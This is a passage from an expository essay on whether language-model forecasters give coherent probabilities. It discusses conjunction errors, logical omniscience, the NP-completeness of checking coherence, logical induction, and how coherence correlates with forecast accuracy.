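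Potash's HoVer items test for the same bias, because each target claim is true only if all its parts are. A model that overrates conjunctions will tend to give direct answers higher than its own sums. Haiku's and DeepSeek's direct answers did average about 0.2 above their sums, each on one version of the items, but Gemini's were 0.32 below its sums on the version with verbal descriptions. Even for Haiku and DeepSeek, a shared lean in one direction accounts for at most a sixth of the squared lasting gap, so most of their conflict must have other causes.

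Jhang used character sketches. In one, Tomasz is 34, spends his weekends hiking and keeps a notebook of the birds he has seen. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2% chance that he both drives a long-haul truck for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. This would be incoherent if the model gave a lower probability to truck driving alone. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at its high reasoning setting rated such conjunctions below their less likely part, as coherence requires, even when each statement had its own query. Their answers on individual sketches could still be incoherent.

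### Separate sessions

The answers also conflict because each question is asked in a separate session. In the stock test, putting the questions in one query almost eliminated the conflicts, and Jhang found a smaller effect for conjunctions. Four model configurations estimated the probabilities of two statements, their conjunction and their disjunction, either in four separate calls or in one. The conjunction's probability, relative to that of the less likely statement, was 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher in the separate calls than in the single call. A single call gives the model both the logical relation between the statements and its other answers, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

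Jhang also had the models give five weighted estimates of each probability instead of one. For the statement about Tomasz, GPT-6.1 Sol gave estimates from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%, almost the same as its single answer of 2%. This method produced no confirmed change in how the models rated conjunctions. A model that makes five estimates for one statement still has no related statements to compare.

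Answers from separate sessions don't have to conflict. GPT-6.1 Sol answered Potash's pump and plant items in separate queries, and its mean gap was 0.000 on those with every number given. These items require a definite calculation, which leads to the same result in every session.

In another of Jhang's experiments, four smaller models read either the success rates or the failure rates of the same two groups and gave the overall chance of success. The two versions describe the same facts, so the answers should match. When the models answered directly, their answers to the two versions differed by 9.2 percentage points on average. When the prompt told them to work through the arithmetic, the difference fell to zero, although they still answered each version in a separate call.

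## Can a reasoner with limited computation be coherent?

In Jhang's experiment with success and failure rates, a short calculation was enough to make the models' answers agree. Coherence can also depend on much longer calculations, and its definition makes no exception for them. A coherent forecaster must give every logical truth a probability of 100%, even one nobody has proved, and must give logically equivalent claims equal probabilities, even if nobody has noticed the equivalence. Philosophers call this requirement *logical omniscience*.

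### A bet on a remote digit of π

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The digits of π follow from its definition, so the claim is either true in every possible world or false in every one. A coherent forecaster must therefore give it 100% if it is true and 0% if it is false. Someone who has not worked out the digit would sensibly answer about 10%, which is incoherent either way.

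The requirement also affects ordinary forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a train a 40% chance of being late. If she doesn't know the 87,653rd digit of π, she would sensibly give about 4% to "the train will be late and the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". Coherence requires 40% if the digit is a 7 and 0% if it is not.

Leonard Savage, who helped found the modern theory of personal probability, raised this difficulty himself. In *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, Ian Hacking (1967) quotes Savage's remark that a person who had to bet on a remote digit of π could comply with the theory only by computing it, which would be wasteful if the computation cost more than the prize.

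A computer can now find this digit almost instantly, but faster machines still have the same problem with harder questions. Theorems proved in the 1930s by Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing imply that no program that always gives an answer can be coherent about every statement of arithmetic.

Assuming a logically omniscient bettor can also distort a score. Suppose a tester asks whether each of 100 remote digits is a 7, and ten of them are. A forecaster who answers 10% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.09. But a bettor who has computed the digits can buy a one-unit bet on a true claim for 0.10 and collect 1, so the capped-stake profit is 0.90. A forecaster who answers 50% every time has a much worse Brier score, 0.25, but the capped-stake profit against that forecaster is only 0.50.

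### When the bettor has a proof

Garrabrant and colleagues, citing the philosopher Ellery Eells, point out that a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against anyone who doesn't know a logical fact that the bookmaker knows. The sure profit then seems to show only that the bookmaker knows more.

A bettor who has already seen how a coin landed can also beat a forecaster who says 50%, but nobody would call the 50% irrational. The formal difference is that the coin could have landed the other way, so the forecaster would gain in one of the two possible worlds, whereas π has the same digits in all of them. In both cases, though, the forecaster lost only because the bettor had more information.

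In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Garber calls it absurd to treat logical and factual ignorance so differently. He thinks it is no more irrational not to know the smallest prime above one million than not to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

This defence doesn't help a forecaster who gives 60% to each of two opposing parties. The arbitrageur can profit from those answers knowing only that exactly one party will win, which anyone who understands the questions also knows. The forecaster could have found the losing bets by looking at its own answers.

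Hacking's solution was to judge people by what they know. A person must give a logical truth 100% only if they know it is true, and a sure loss counts against them only if they would lose in every world they cannot rule out. By this standard, a 10% forecast for the digit of π is coherent until the forecaster computes the digit.

Garber objects to tying coherence to a person's logical knowledge, because the resulting theory keeps little of the mathematics of probability and depends on the disputed notion of knowledge. That notion is even harder to apply to language models, since a model may use a fact in one session and fail to use it in another.

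### Learning what a theory entails

Garber wanted a theory in which people can learn logical facts, because scientists often do. In 1915, Einstein argued for his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained a peculiarity of Mercury's orbit. Astronomers had known about the peculiarity for more than half a century, so learning of it can't be what raised Einstein's confidence. Garber concludes that Einstein's confidence rose when he discovered that the theory entailed the observation, an entailment that a logically omniscient reasoner would already have known.

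Garber's solution is to treat "the theory entails the observation" as a separate claim and ignore its internal structure. The forecaster lists the relevant claims, and every assignment of true or false to them counts as a possible world. Suppose Einstein had given 30% to the theory, 50% to the entailment and 24% to both being true. These probabilities are coherent over the four combinations of true and false. On finding the derivation, he would have dropped the worlds without the entailment and divided 24% by 50%, raising his confidence in the theory to 48%.

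Garber adds a rule to make such claims behave like entailments. If a forecaster is sure of A, and sure that A entails B, it must be sure of B. He proves that a coherent forecaster can obey this rule and still give almost every entailment claim a probability strictly between 0% and 100%. The only exceptions, which must get 0%, are claims that a tautology entails a contradiction.

This approach requires too little of a forecaster, who could give 1% to an obvious entailment without offering a bettor a sure profit. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly criticize proposals that relax the laws of probability until someone finds a proof, because those proposals don't settle which probabilities to assign in the meantime.

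Taken too far, Garber's approach would count even obviously incoherent forecasts as coherent. If we treated "the Democrats win" and "the Republicans win" as unrelated claims, a world where both parties win would count as possible, and giving each a 60% probability would be coherent. The approach therefore needs a way to decide which logical relations a forecaster should respect. The philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed in 2004 that this should depend on how much deduction the reasoner can carry out.

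### How hard it is to check coherence

Even Garber's standard is demanding, because the forecaster's probabilities must still fit together across every claim built with "and", "or" and "not". Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, studied how hard this is to check. Given a list of statements, each joining basic claims or their negations with "or", and a probability for each statement, the task is to decide whether any distribution over possible worlds produces all the probabilities.

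In an example from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, A has a probability of 0.8, B has 0.3, and "A implies B" has 0.6. No probability distribution fits all three numbers, because A must happen without B with probability at least 0.5. "A implies B" is false whenever that happens, so its probability can't exceed 0.5.

This example has four possible worlds, but the number doubles with each new basic claim, and 100 unrelated claims give about 10³⁰ worlds. The linear program for the capped-stake profit has one constraint per world, so solving it directly soon becomes impossible.

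Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved that the problem is *NP-complete*. Given a distribution that produces a set of probabilities, anyone can confirm with simple arithmetic that the set is coherent, but nobody knows a method that finds such a distribution quickly in every case. If 100 probabilities are coherent, some distribution over at most 101 worlds produces them all, but finding it requires picking those worlds out of 10³⁰. A method that always found the distribution quickly would also quickly solve a huge class of other problems that have resisted fast methods for decades.

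One of these is colouring a map in red, green and blue so that neighbouring regions never match. Georgakopoulos and colleagues show how to turn it into a question about coherence. We give each region a probability of one third for each colour, and we give 100% to the statements that no region has two colours and that no two neighbours share a colour.

If these probabilities are coherent, each region has exactly one colour in every world with nonzero probability, because its three colours never overlap and their probabilities add up to 100%. Each of those worlds is a correct colouring. Conversely, if a correct colouring exists, we can make two more by rotating the colours, and giving each of the three a probability of one third produces the stated probabilities. So a fast test for coherence would also be a fast test for whether a map can be coloured. A map with 10 regions and 20 borders needs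 only 120 probabilities, each for a statement involving at most two basic claims.

*Correlation polytopes* (Pitowsky, 1991) studies the same kind of problem geometrically. The coherent answers to a set of claims fill a shape whose corners are the possible worlds, as in de Finetti's argument, and each flat face represents a condition that coherent answers must meet. Pitowsky identified a large family of these faces. Dragonevskiy cites both papers for the result that checking full coherence is NP-complete.

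NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many cases are easy. Georgakopoulos and colleagues give a fast method for statements that mention at most two basic claims each, if the links between the claims form no loops.

The result is also about checking existing probabilities, and producing coherent ones can be much easier. For example, a forecaster could imagine 400 ways the future might go, keep the list, and answer every question with the share of futures in which the claim is true. The answers to any set of questions built with "and", "or" and "not" would be coherent because they all come from the same distribution. Paleka and colleagues' imagined forecaster gives conflicting answers because it estimates each one from fresh simulations. The list would not make the forecaster accurate, since an event that happens in none of the 400 futures would get 0% even if its real chance were one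 in a thousand.

### Three votes that cannot all differ

A set of answers can pass every small check and still be badly incoherent. Suppose three committee members, A, B and C, will each vote yes or no on a proposal. A model gives each of them a 50% chance of voting yes. For each pair of members, it also gives a 100% chance that the two will vote differently.

The answers about any two members are coherent. For A and B, we can give half the probability to a world where A votes yes and B votes no, and half to the reverse. But three people can't all disagree with one another when there are only two ways to vote, so at most two of the three claims can be true.

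The arbitrageur sells a one-third-unit bet on each claim and takes in 1.00 in total.

| Votes | True claims | Arbitrageur pays out | Arbitrageur's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three the same | None | 0 | 1.00 |
| A alone on one side | A and B differ, A and C differ | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| B alone on one side | A and B differ, B and C differ | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| C alone on one side | B and C differ, A and C differ | 0.67 | 0.33 |

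The bettor can make a sure profit of one third of a unit, more than against a model that answers 50% to all the stock questions. This is possible because the claims form a loop from A to B to C and back to A. If we remove any one of the three claims, the remaining answers are coherent.

When contradictory claims form a longer loop, a check has to cover more of them at once to find the conflict. Suppose 11 people sit in a ring and a model assigns probability 1 to each pair of neighbors voting differently. Any ten of these 11 predictions can be true together, but not all 11, because yes and no votes can't alternate around a ring with an odd number of people. The arbitrageur has to bet on all 11 predictions to make the sure profit of 1/11, or about 0.09.

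### Traders who can combine only a few claims

Dragonevskiy's limits on how many claims an arbitrageur may combine give a graded standard of coherence. At level k, the arbitrageur may combine at most k claims, which must be linked by a rule from a fixed list. Level 2 covers negations and rewordings. Level 3 adds conjunctions and inferences such as "A is taller than B, B is taller than C, so A is taller than C".

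He proves that the best profit at level k equals the largest correction that any single permitted group of claims needs to become coherent by itself. In the committee example, a level-2 trader finds no profit, and a level-3 trader finds the full profit only if the list includes a rule that the three claims cannot all be true.

For any fixed level, the amount of checking grows manageably with the number of claims. Among 100 claims there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and each group of three involves at most eight possible worlds. But the number of groups rises quickly with the level, to about 17 trillion groups of ten. Garrabrant and colleagues limit traders by running time instead of by the number of claims they combine.

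Dragonevskiy concludes that any reasoner with limited computation can be coherent only up to some level, which he calls its degree of understanding. This doesn't follow from the complexity result alone. The forecaster with a list of 400 futures does very little computation, yet it would be safe from traders at every level for claims built with "and", "or" and "not". The levels measure how much coherence someone with limited computation can check, and a reasoner that forms its answers well may be much more coherent than that.

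Small violations can also add up. Suppose a model assigns probabilities to 21 claims, each of which implies the next, so the probabilities should never fall along the chain. The model starts at 90% and drops by two points at each step, ending at 50%. A trader who compares only neighbouring claims makes a sure profit of 0.01. A trader who knows that the first claim implies the last can sell the first, buy the last and make a sure profit of 0.20.

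Another of Dragonevskiy's theorems shows that the total error in such a chain is at most the sum of the errors at each step. If the steps rely on additional premises, doubt about those premises adds to the total in the same way.

The trader who earns a profit of 0.20 bets on only two claims, but has to know all 20 implications between them. So the number of claims in a bet is a poor guide to how much computation it takes to find the bet.

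### Which violations limited computation excuses

Limited computation does not excuse failures on most negations and paraphrases. A reader who understands two questions can usually see at once when one is the opposite of the other. Yet o1-mini failed more than half of its negation and paraphrase checks, though badly worded questions may explain some of the failures.

A model also doesn't need to know the facts to be coherent. If it doesn't know which of two rivers is longer, it can answer 50% both to a question about them and to its negation or rewording, and a trader can't make a sure profit. Dragonevskiy measured the profit from such pairs by topic, using a seven-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family. The median profit was zero for questions about capital cities, but 0.43 for comparing the heights of mountains and 0.48 for the lengths of rivers. The most a trader could make from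 a pair is 0.50, when the model is certain of both a claim and its opposite, or gives 100% and 0% to two wordings of the same claim.

A reasoner with limited computation can also answer stock questions coherently. Andrews and Sarkar's 14 questions about one day involve only four possible worlds, and GPT-OSS-120B had enough computation to answer them almost perfectly coherently in a single query. Four ranges on each of four days make only 256 worlds, which a computer can handle easily.

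A chain of implications is easy to check when every link is written out, because the reasoner only has to compare neighbouring claims to see whether the probability ever falls. Checking takes much more computation when the reasoner has to discover the links, since a proof may require a search through an enormous number of possible steps. A forecaster that has not found the proof is in the same position as someone who has not computed a digit of π. Large sets of claims with many loops can be just as hard to check, even when every link is stated.

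In chess, limited computation excuses some incoherence but not all of it. The result of a position under perfect play follows from the rules, so a coherent forecaster would have to be certain about every position, and no program has the computation for that. It would be unreasonable to fault Leela Chess Zero for giving a middling evaluation to a position that is a forced win in 40 moves. But recognising that a rotated board is equivalent to the original takes no search, so limited computation doesn't excuse Leela's differing evaluations of the two.

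A tester can ask a language model directly whether it recognises a logical relation. If the model correctly says in one session that two claims are opposites, but gives each a probability of 60% in other sessions, the difficulty of working out the relation does not explain the conflict.

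## What is it to be safe from every efficiently computable trader?

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) limits the computation behind a bet instead of the number of claims in it. An *efficiently computable trader* is a betting strategy that a program can carry out in time polynomial in the number of days elapsed. A reasoner meets the *logical induction criterion*, and is called a *logical inductor*, if no such trader can make unlimited profits from the reasoner's probabilities while risking only a limited amount.

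### Prices, proofs and traders

The setting is a market that opens every day forever. Each day the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. The price is the reasoner's probability that the sentence is true, and a share in the sentence pays one unit if it is. Sentences can describe computations as well as numbers, for example "this program outputs 0 when given the number 7".

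Meanwhile a *deductive process*, which is like a slow theorem-prover, publishes a growing list of proved sentences. In the main example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner has to set sensible prices for sentences that are not on the list yet.

A trader sees all the prices so far, including today's, and decides how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. The program that works out the strategy may take n² or n¹⁰ steps on day n, but not 2ⁿ. The size of each order must also vary continuously with the prices, so a trader can't switch abruptly from buying to selling when a price crosses a threshold.

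Some sentences can be neither proved nor refuted, so their shares may never pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings in every world that the published proofs leave open. Such a world only has to respect "and", "or" and "not" and make every published sentence true, so a world with the wrong digit of π counts until a proof rules it out. The trader gets no credit for a logical fact until the deductive process publishes it, which answers the objection that a bookmaker with a proof can beat anyone who lacks it.

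A trader *exploits* the market if the value of its holdings, across all days and all worlds not yet ruled out on each day, has a lower limit but no upper limit. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.50 forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has spent 4.50 by day 9 and would lose it all in a world where the sentence is false. From day 10, every share is worth one unit, and the trader gains 0.50 a day without end.

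A single sure profit is enough for a Dutch book but not for exploitation, however large it is, because it is limited. A trader can also exploit the market without any sure profit. Suppose the price of a sentence that nobody can ever refute sinks towards zero. A trader buys one share when the price falls below 1/2, another below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. The trader never spends more than one unit in total but collects an unlimited number of shares. Those shares are worth an unlimited amount in the worlds where the sentence is true, and the proofs never rule out all of those worlds.

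### A trader who profits from a repeated mistake

Suppose that every day the reasoner prices a new sentence and its negation at 0.60 each. As in the election example, a trader can sell one share of each for a sure profit of 0.20. After 1,000 days the trader has gained 200 units without ever risking a loss.

The continuity rule forbids the trader from jumping from no order to selling one share of each as soon as the two prices add up to more than 1, so it has to scale the order. It does nothing when the prices add up to 1 or less, and when they add up to 1 + x, it sells x shares of each. It then takes in x(1 + x), pays out x, and keeps x². In the example x is 0.20, so the trader gains 0.04 a day. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a similar trader who compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation.

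The trader's total gain is the sum of x² over all the days. It never falls below zero, so if it grows without limit the trader exploits the market. A logical inductor's prices must therefore keep the sum finite. For any fixed size, such as 0.20 or 0.01, an excess at least that large can occur on only finitely many days. The excess must also shrink fast enough. An excess of 1/n on day n gives a finite total gain, but an excess of 1/√n does not. A second trader, who buys both shares when their prices add up to less than 1, limits shortfalls in the same way.

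Other patterns take longer to exploit because the relation between the sentences needs a proof. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and the reasoner prices each output at 0.50. A trader sells one share of each for a total of 1.50. Until the deductive process has run the program, some open world makes all three sentences true, and in that world the trader would owe 3.00. Once the output is known, only one share pays 1.00, so the trader keeps 0.50.

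To limit the risk, the trader waits for each result before betting on the next input. The waits may keep getting longer, but the market never closes, so the gains still have no limit. Garrabrant and colleagues use this argument to prove that if a program can efficiently write down such sets of alternatives, the total price of the nth set on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the individual answers are still unknown.

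### Finding prices that resist every trader

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm finds prices safe from every efficiently computable trader at once, which is not obviously possible for a computer. It merges the traders into one, called the firm, and then sets prices to guard against the firm.

No general method can tell whether an arbitrary program runs in polynomial time. The firm avoids this problem by listing every pair of a program and a polynomial. It runs each program for only as many steps as its polynomial allows, and places no order for a program that overruns. Every efficiently computable trader appears on this list, and on day n the firm uses only the first n entries.

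The firm then makes copies of each trader with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on. A copy with budget b follows the original trader's orders but scales them down whenever it could otherwise lose more than b in some open world. The copy of trader k with budget b gets a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. With these weights, the copies together can never lose more than two units.

Suppose that trader 5 exploits the market and always risks less than three units. Its copy with a budget of three makes the same trades, and the firm holds 1/256 of that copy. A 256th of an unlimited gain is still unlimited, and the firm's shares of the other copies can lose at most two units in total, so the firm exploits the market too. The reasoner therefore only needs prices that the firm can't exploit.

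The proof that such prices exist uses a rule that raises the price of any share the firm would buy and lowers the price of any share it would sell, keeping every price between 0 and 1. Because the firm's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only shares priced at 1 and sells only shares priced at 0, and neither trade can make money.

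The algorithm searches for prices close enough to this point that the firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ on day n in any world. Its gains over all days then total at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so the firm can't exploit the market, and therefore no efficiently computable trader can.

The continuity rule matters most for sentences about the market itself, such as "today's price of this sentence is below 0.50". That sentence is true at any price below 0.50, so everyone should buy, and false at 0.50 or above, so everyone should sell. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, no price would balance their orders. But a trader whose orders change continuously with price, and who buys at low prices and sells at high ones, must do neither at some price in between. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's prices for a series of such sentences, one for each day, approach 0.50.

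### What the criterion guarantees

Garrabrant and colleagues listed properties that philosophers and mathematicians have wanted from a reasoner who is uncertain about logic. Their definition requires only two of them, that a program can compute the prices and that efficient traders can't exploit them. They proved that ten more follow from it.

In a market that is safe from every efficiently computable trader, the price of every sentence settles to a limit. If a price kept swinging below 0.40 and above 0.60, a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, gaining at least 0.20 each time. The limiting prices are also coherent, with every theorem at 1 and every refutable sentence at 0.

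Coherence in the limit is a weak guarantee. A reasoner could price every sentence at 0 and raise the price to 1 on the day a proof appears. Every theorem would eventually have the right price, but the reasoner would never anticipate a proof.

Logical inductors anticipate proofs. Suppose the slow program from earlier always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general, although running the program confirms it for any particular input. The nth sentence states that the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2, and checking it takes 2ⁿ days. The price of the nth sentence on day n still approaches 1 as n grows, so the prices anticipate the proofs by an ever larger margin. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying the underpriced sentences and profit when the proofs arrive. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after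 verifying enough of them.

When the sentences follow no usable pattern, their prices approach the fraction of them that are true. For example, each sentence in a series might state that a digit of π is 7, with the digits at ever more remote positions. If no efficient method predicts which of these sentences are true, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 0.10. If the prices stayed at 0.08, a trader could buy every sentence and gain 0.02 a share on average. A logical inductor therefore has to learn to forecast 10% for a remote digit, even though that forecast is incoherent by de Finetti's standard. Once the deductive process works out the digit, the price moves to 0 or 1.

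Prices also come to reflect relations between sentences while it is still hard to tell which sentences are true. For example, if exactly three in every group of seven are true, the seven prices in a group eventually add up to about 3.

Calibration is less certain. Among sentences priced near 80%, about 80% turn out true if the proportion settles down, but it may not. Garrabrant and colleagues describe clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on sentences, where one unpredictable digit of π determines whether all the sentences in a cluster are true or all are false. A price of 50% is right for each sentence. But after the fourth cluster, at least 90% of the sentences so far have the same truth value, so the reasoner would do very poorly on a calibration test.

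### What the criterion leaves open

All of these guarantees concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether the criterion holds, so a logical inductor with every price on day 23 set to zero is still a logical inductor. In the example with prices of 0.60 and 0.60, the mistake could last a million days. The trader who sells x shares would have gained 40,000 units, but that amount is finite, so the market could still meet the criterion.

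We also can't compute, in general, how long the errors will last. Suppose a program could give us, for any sentence, a deadline after which its price would stay above 0.99 if the sentence were provable, and a similar deadline for every other level below 1. We could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking its price against the deadlines. The search finds a proof if one exists. Otherwise the price settles below 1, so it is eventually below some level whose deadline has passed. But no program can decide provability in arithmetic, so no program can compute the deadlines.

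The algorithm is also far too slow to run. It finds each day's prices by trying one set after another, and for each set it checks every assignment of true and false to the sentences the firm trades. Forty sentences have about a trillion such assignments. Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend the algorithm for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, which no computer can carry out but which resembles practical methods that combine many predictors.

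The algorithm doesn't choose which questions deserve more thought, either. Garrabrant and colleagues add in their 2017 paper that how it updates its prices is not very transparent.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory sets no upper bound on what a reasoner with limited computation can do, and gives no effective estimate of how much computation a task will need. We therefore can't use the theory to decide how much incoherence to excuse in a real reasoner with a given amount of computing power.

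### Judging choices instead of prices

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose a related standard for an agent that faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, the agent picks one of the available options, estimates that option's reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the reward. Its competitors are *hypotheses*, which are all the strategies that a program can compute within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward.

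The agent meets the standard if it satisfies two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have a reason to reject it. The agent has to test the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the total by which the rewards fall short of the promises must grow without limit.

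For example, suppose the agent can take either a sure payment of 0.60 or a remote binary digit of π, which pays 0 or 1. One hypothesis recommends the sure payment and promises 0.60. The payment always matches the promise, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely many times and must come to estimate at least 0.60. The agent's estimates can't be too high on average, so it must also earn at least 0.60 on average. If it can't predict the digits, it can earn that much only by taking the sure payment almost every time. If the sure payment were 0.40 instead, a hypothesis could recommend the digit and promise 0.49. The digit would pay more than that on average, so the agent would have to learn to choose it.

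Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction for each decision. The highest-bidding hypothesis chooses the option, pays its bid, and collects the reward. No hypothesis can bid more than its wealth, so those that keep bidding more than they earn run out of money. A small allowance lets them bid again later. The agent's total overestimate of its rewards is at most the sum of the allowances. With the paper's example allowance, that sum is about 24 units over the first million decisions, or about 0.00002 per decision.

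The auction takes only slightly more time to run than the hypotheses. Except in trivial cases, no agent could meet the standard within the same time limit as the hypotheses.

This agent avoids Dutch books for a different reason from a logical inductor. If refusing all bets pays 0.50 and accepting a losing set of bets pays 0.40, the agent learns to refuse almost every time. It could do so without ever having coherent probabilities, because it gives an estimate only for the option it chooses in each decision, and the standard doesn't require its estimates for a claim and its negation to add up to 1. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified standard could imply the kind of coherence that logical inductors have.

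Their standard also ignores what the rejected options would have paid, because an option's value can depend on the agent's own choice. In one of their examples, an agent can take a sure 0.50 or an option that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure 0.50 and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew both values and its own choice in advance would always want to switch. Under their standard, the agent learns to take the 0.50. As with logical induction, the guarantee holds only in the long run, so the agent may choose badly at first.

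### What carries over to a test of a language model

A language model in a forecasting test gives one finite set of answers, and bets don't change them. Andrews notes that the logical induction criterion is similar in principle to his own penalty for incoherence, although the criterion deals with logical statements and his penalty with ordinary events.

Taken literally, the logical induction criterion can't rule out any finite set of answers. If we put the worst answers from any test into the first day's prices of a logical inductor, it will still be a logical inductor.

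A limit on running time also does little to restrict traders in a finite test, because a trader could store the correct answers to a fixed list of questions and look them up almost instantly. Such a trader could profit from a 10% forecast for a digit of π, however far out the digit is. In the endless market, a stored list covers only finitely many sentences, so the gain from it is limited. A finite test has to restrict traders in some other way, such as by fixing their strategies before anyone sees the questions or by limiting how many claims they can combine.

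Paleka and colleagues' ten consistency checks do something like this. The negation check uses the same betting formula whether the event is an election or a Moon landing, so the bettor needs no knowledge of the event. If a model keeps making the same kind of error, a simple trader can keep profiting from it, and the criterion rules out this kind of recurring profit.

We can also ask how an unchanging model would do in an endless market. Suppose that a model answered the 14 stock questions for a new stock-day every day and stayed as incoherent as it was in Andrews and Sarkar's test. A bettor who staked one unit a day would gain 100 units from Mistral Small 3.2 in about 500 days. With GPT-OSS-120B it would take about 48,000 days. Both models would fail the criterion, because the gains never stop. (A trader who had to bet continuously would gain more slowly, but still without limit.)

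An otherwise coherent forecaster that rounded every answer to four decimal places would still fail the criterion. Whenever it gave three equally likely alternatives 0.3333 each, the total would be 0.9999, and a trader could collect the 0.0001 difference from 1. Mistral Small 3.2 fails the criterion too, but the capped-stake profit measures how much the two forecasters differ.

A logical inductor avoids this kind of exploitation because its algorithm sets each day's prices by calculating how the traders would respond to them. A deployed model has no such step, and its errors persist unless its developers retrain it.

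The deductive process suggests one more rule for a finite test, which is to count a sure profit only when the model, asked directly, can confirm the logical relation that produces it. A trader in the endless market likewise gets no credit for a relation until its proof appears.

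## Do more coherent models forecast better?

The guarantees for logical inductors hold only in the long run, so they don't show whether a language model whose forecasts offer a bettor little sure profit today will forecast well. We need data on outcomes to find out. If more coherent models tend to be more accurate, the sure profit could serve as an early estimate of accuracy for forecasts that nobody can check for years.

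Researchers have found a link between coherence and accuracy, both across models and among a single model's answers. They measure it as a correlation, which is 1 when two quantities rise together perfectly, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when they move in perfectly opposite directions. A lower sure profit means more coherent forecasts and a lower Brier score means more accurate ones, so a positive correlation means that the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

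### Forecasters from 2024

Paleka and colleagues built forecasters from nine models, most of them both with and without a prompt to reason before answering. The table shows how the forecasters' average market-maker profit correlated with their Brier scores. The last row gives the correlation between Brier score and a rival predictor, the model's error rate on the college-level questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

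| Check | Market questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| MMLU error rate | 0.55 | 0.38 |

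On the market questions, the conditional check predicted accuracy very well and the negation check predicted it fairly well. On the news questions, forecasters that did better on the negation check were somewhat less accurate. All ten checks together predicted accuracy only slightly better than scores on MMLU, a test that doesn't involve forecasting.

There are too few forecasters to say whether even that small advantage is real. The study lists 15 but excludes any with a Brier score above 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, because a forecaster that was both very inaccurate and very incoherent would have unfairly strengthened the study's case. At most 14 remained. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.62 among 14 forecasters runs from about 0.13 to 0.87, and for 0.55 it runs from about 0.03 to 0.84. The true uncertainty is larger, because some forecasters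 are the same model with different prompts and so aren't independent.

The result for the conditional check is firmer, since its interval on the market questions starts at about 0.76. But it is the highest of ten noisy results, so it is likely to be an overestimate. Still, the double conditional check, which tests a similar skill, did well on both sets of questions.

Hedging may explain why some checks predict accuracy better than others. A model that answers 50% to everything fails only the "but" check and the two conditional checks, and these three have the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions. A forecaster that stays close to 50% when it is unsure will look coherent on negations and paraphrases, whether or not its caution is justified. This explanation fits the market questions less well, because the correlation for "but" was only 0.20 on them.

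The results also depend on how we score incoherence. Scoring the same forecasts with the frequentist metric raises the correlations for all checks together to 0.85 and 0.66, and the one for expected evidence on market questions from 0.20 to 0.77. The market-maker metric may have hidden part of the relation, because a few very large discrepancies can dominate an average of its profits.

Differences in training dates could also hide some of the relationship between coherence and accuracy. Paleka and colleagues point out that a stronger model can have a worse Brier score than a weaker one if its training data ends earlier, because it knows less about the events leading up to each question.

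### Fifteen models on stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar ranked their 15 models by capped-stake profit and by Brier score on the same 14 questions about a stock's next daily return. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.91, so a model's two ranks typically differed by less than two places.

The differences in accuracy behind this ranking are small. The Brier scores ran from 0.197 to 0.216, while the profit varied about a hundredfold. The confidence interval for the difference in Brier score excluded zero for only 32 of the 105 pairs of models, compared with 101 pairs for the profit.

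Daily stock returns are very hard to predict, which explains the narrow range of scores. If returns followed a bell curve, a forecaster who knew only the curve would have an average Brier score of about 0.205 on these questions. All 15 models scored close to that. Doing well on this test mostly requires knowing how often returns fall in each range. A model can learn that by counting the past returns in the prompt, which also makes its answers coherent. So the correlation of 0.91 may show only that both scores depend on this simple skill, which does not help a model forecast an election or a war.

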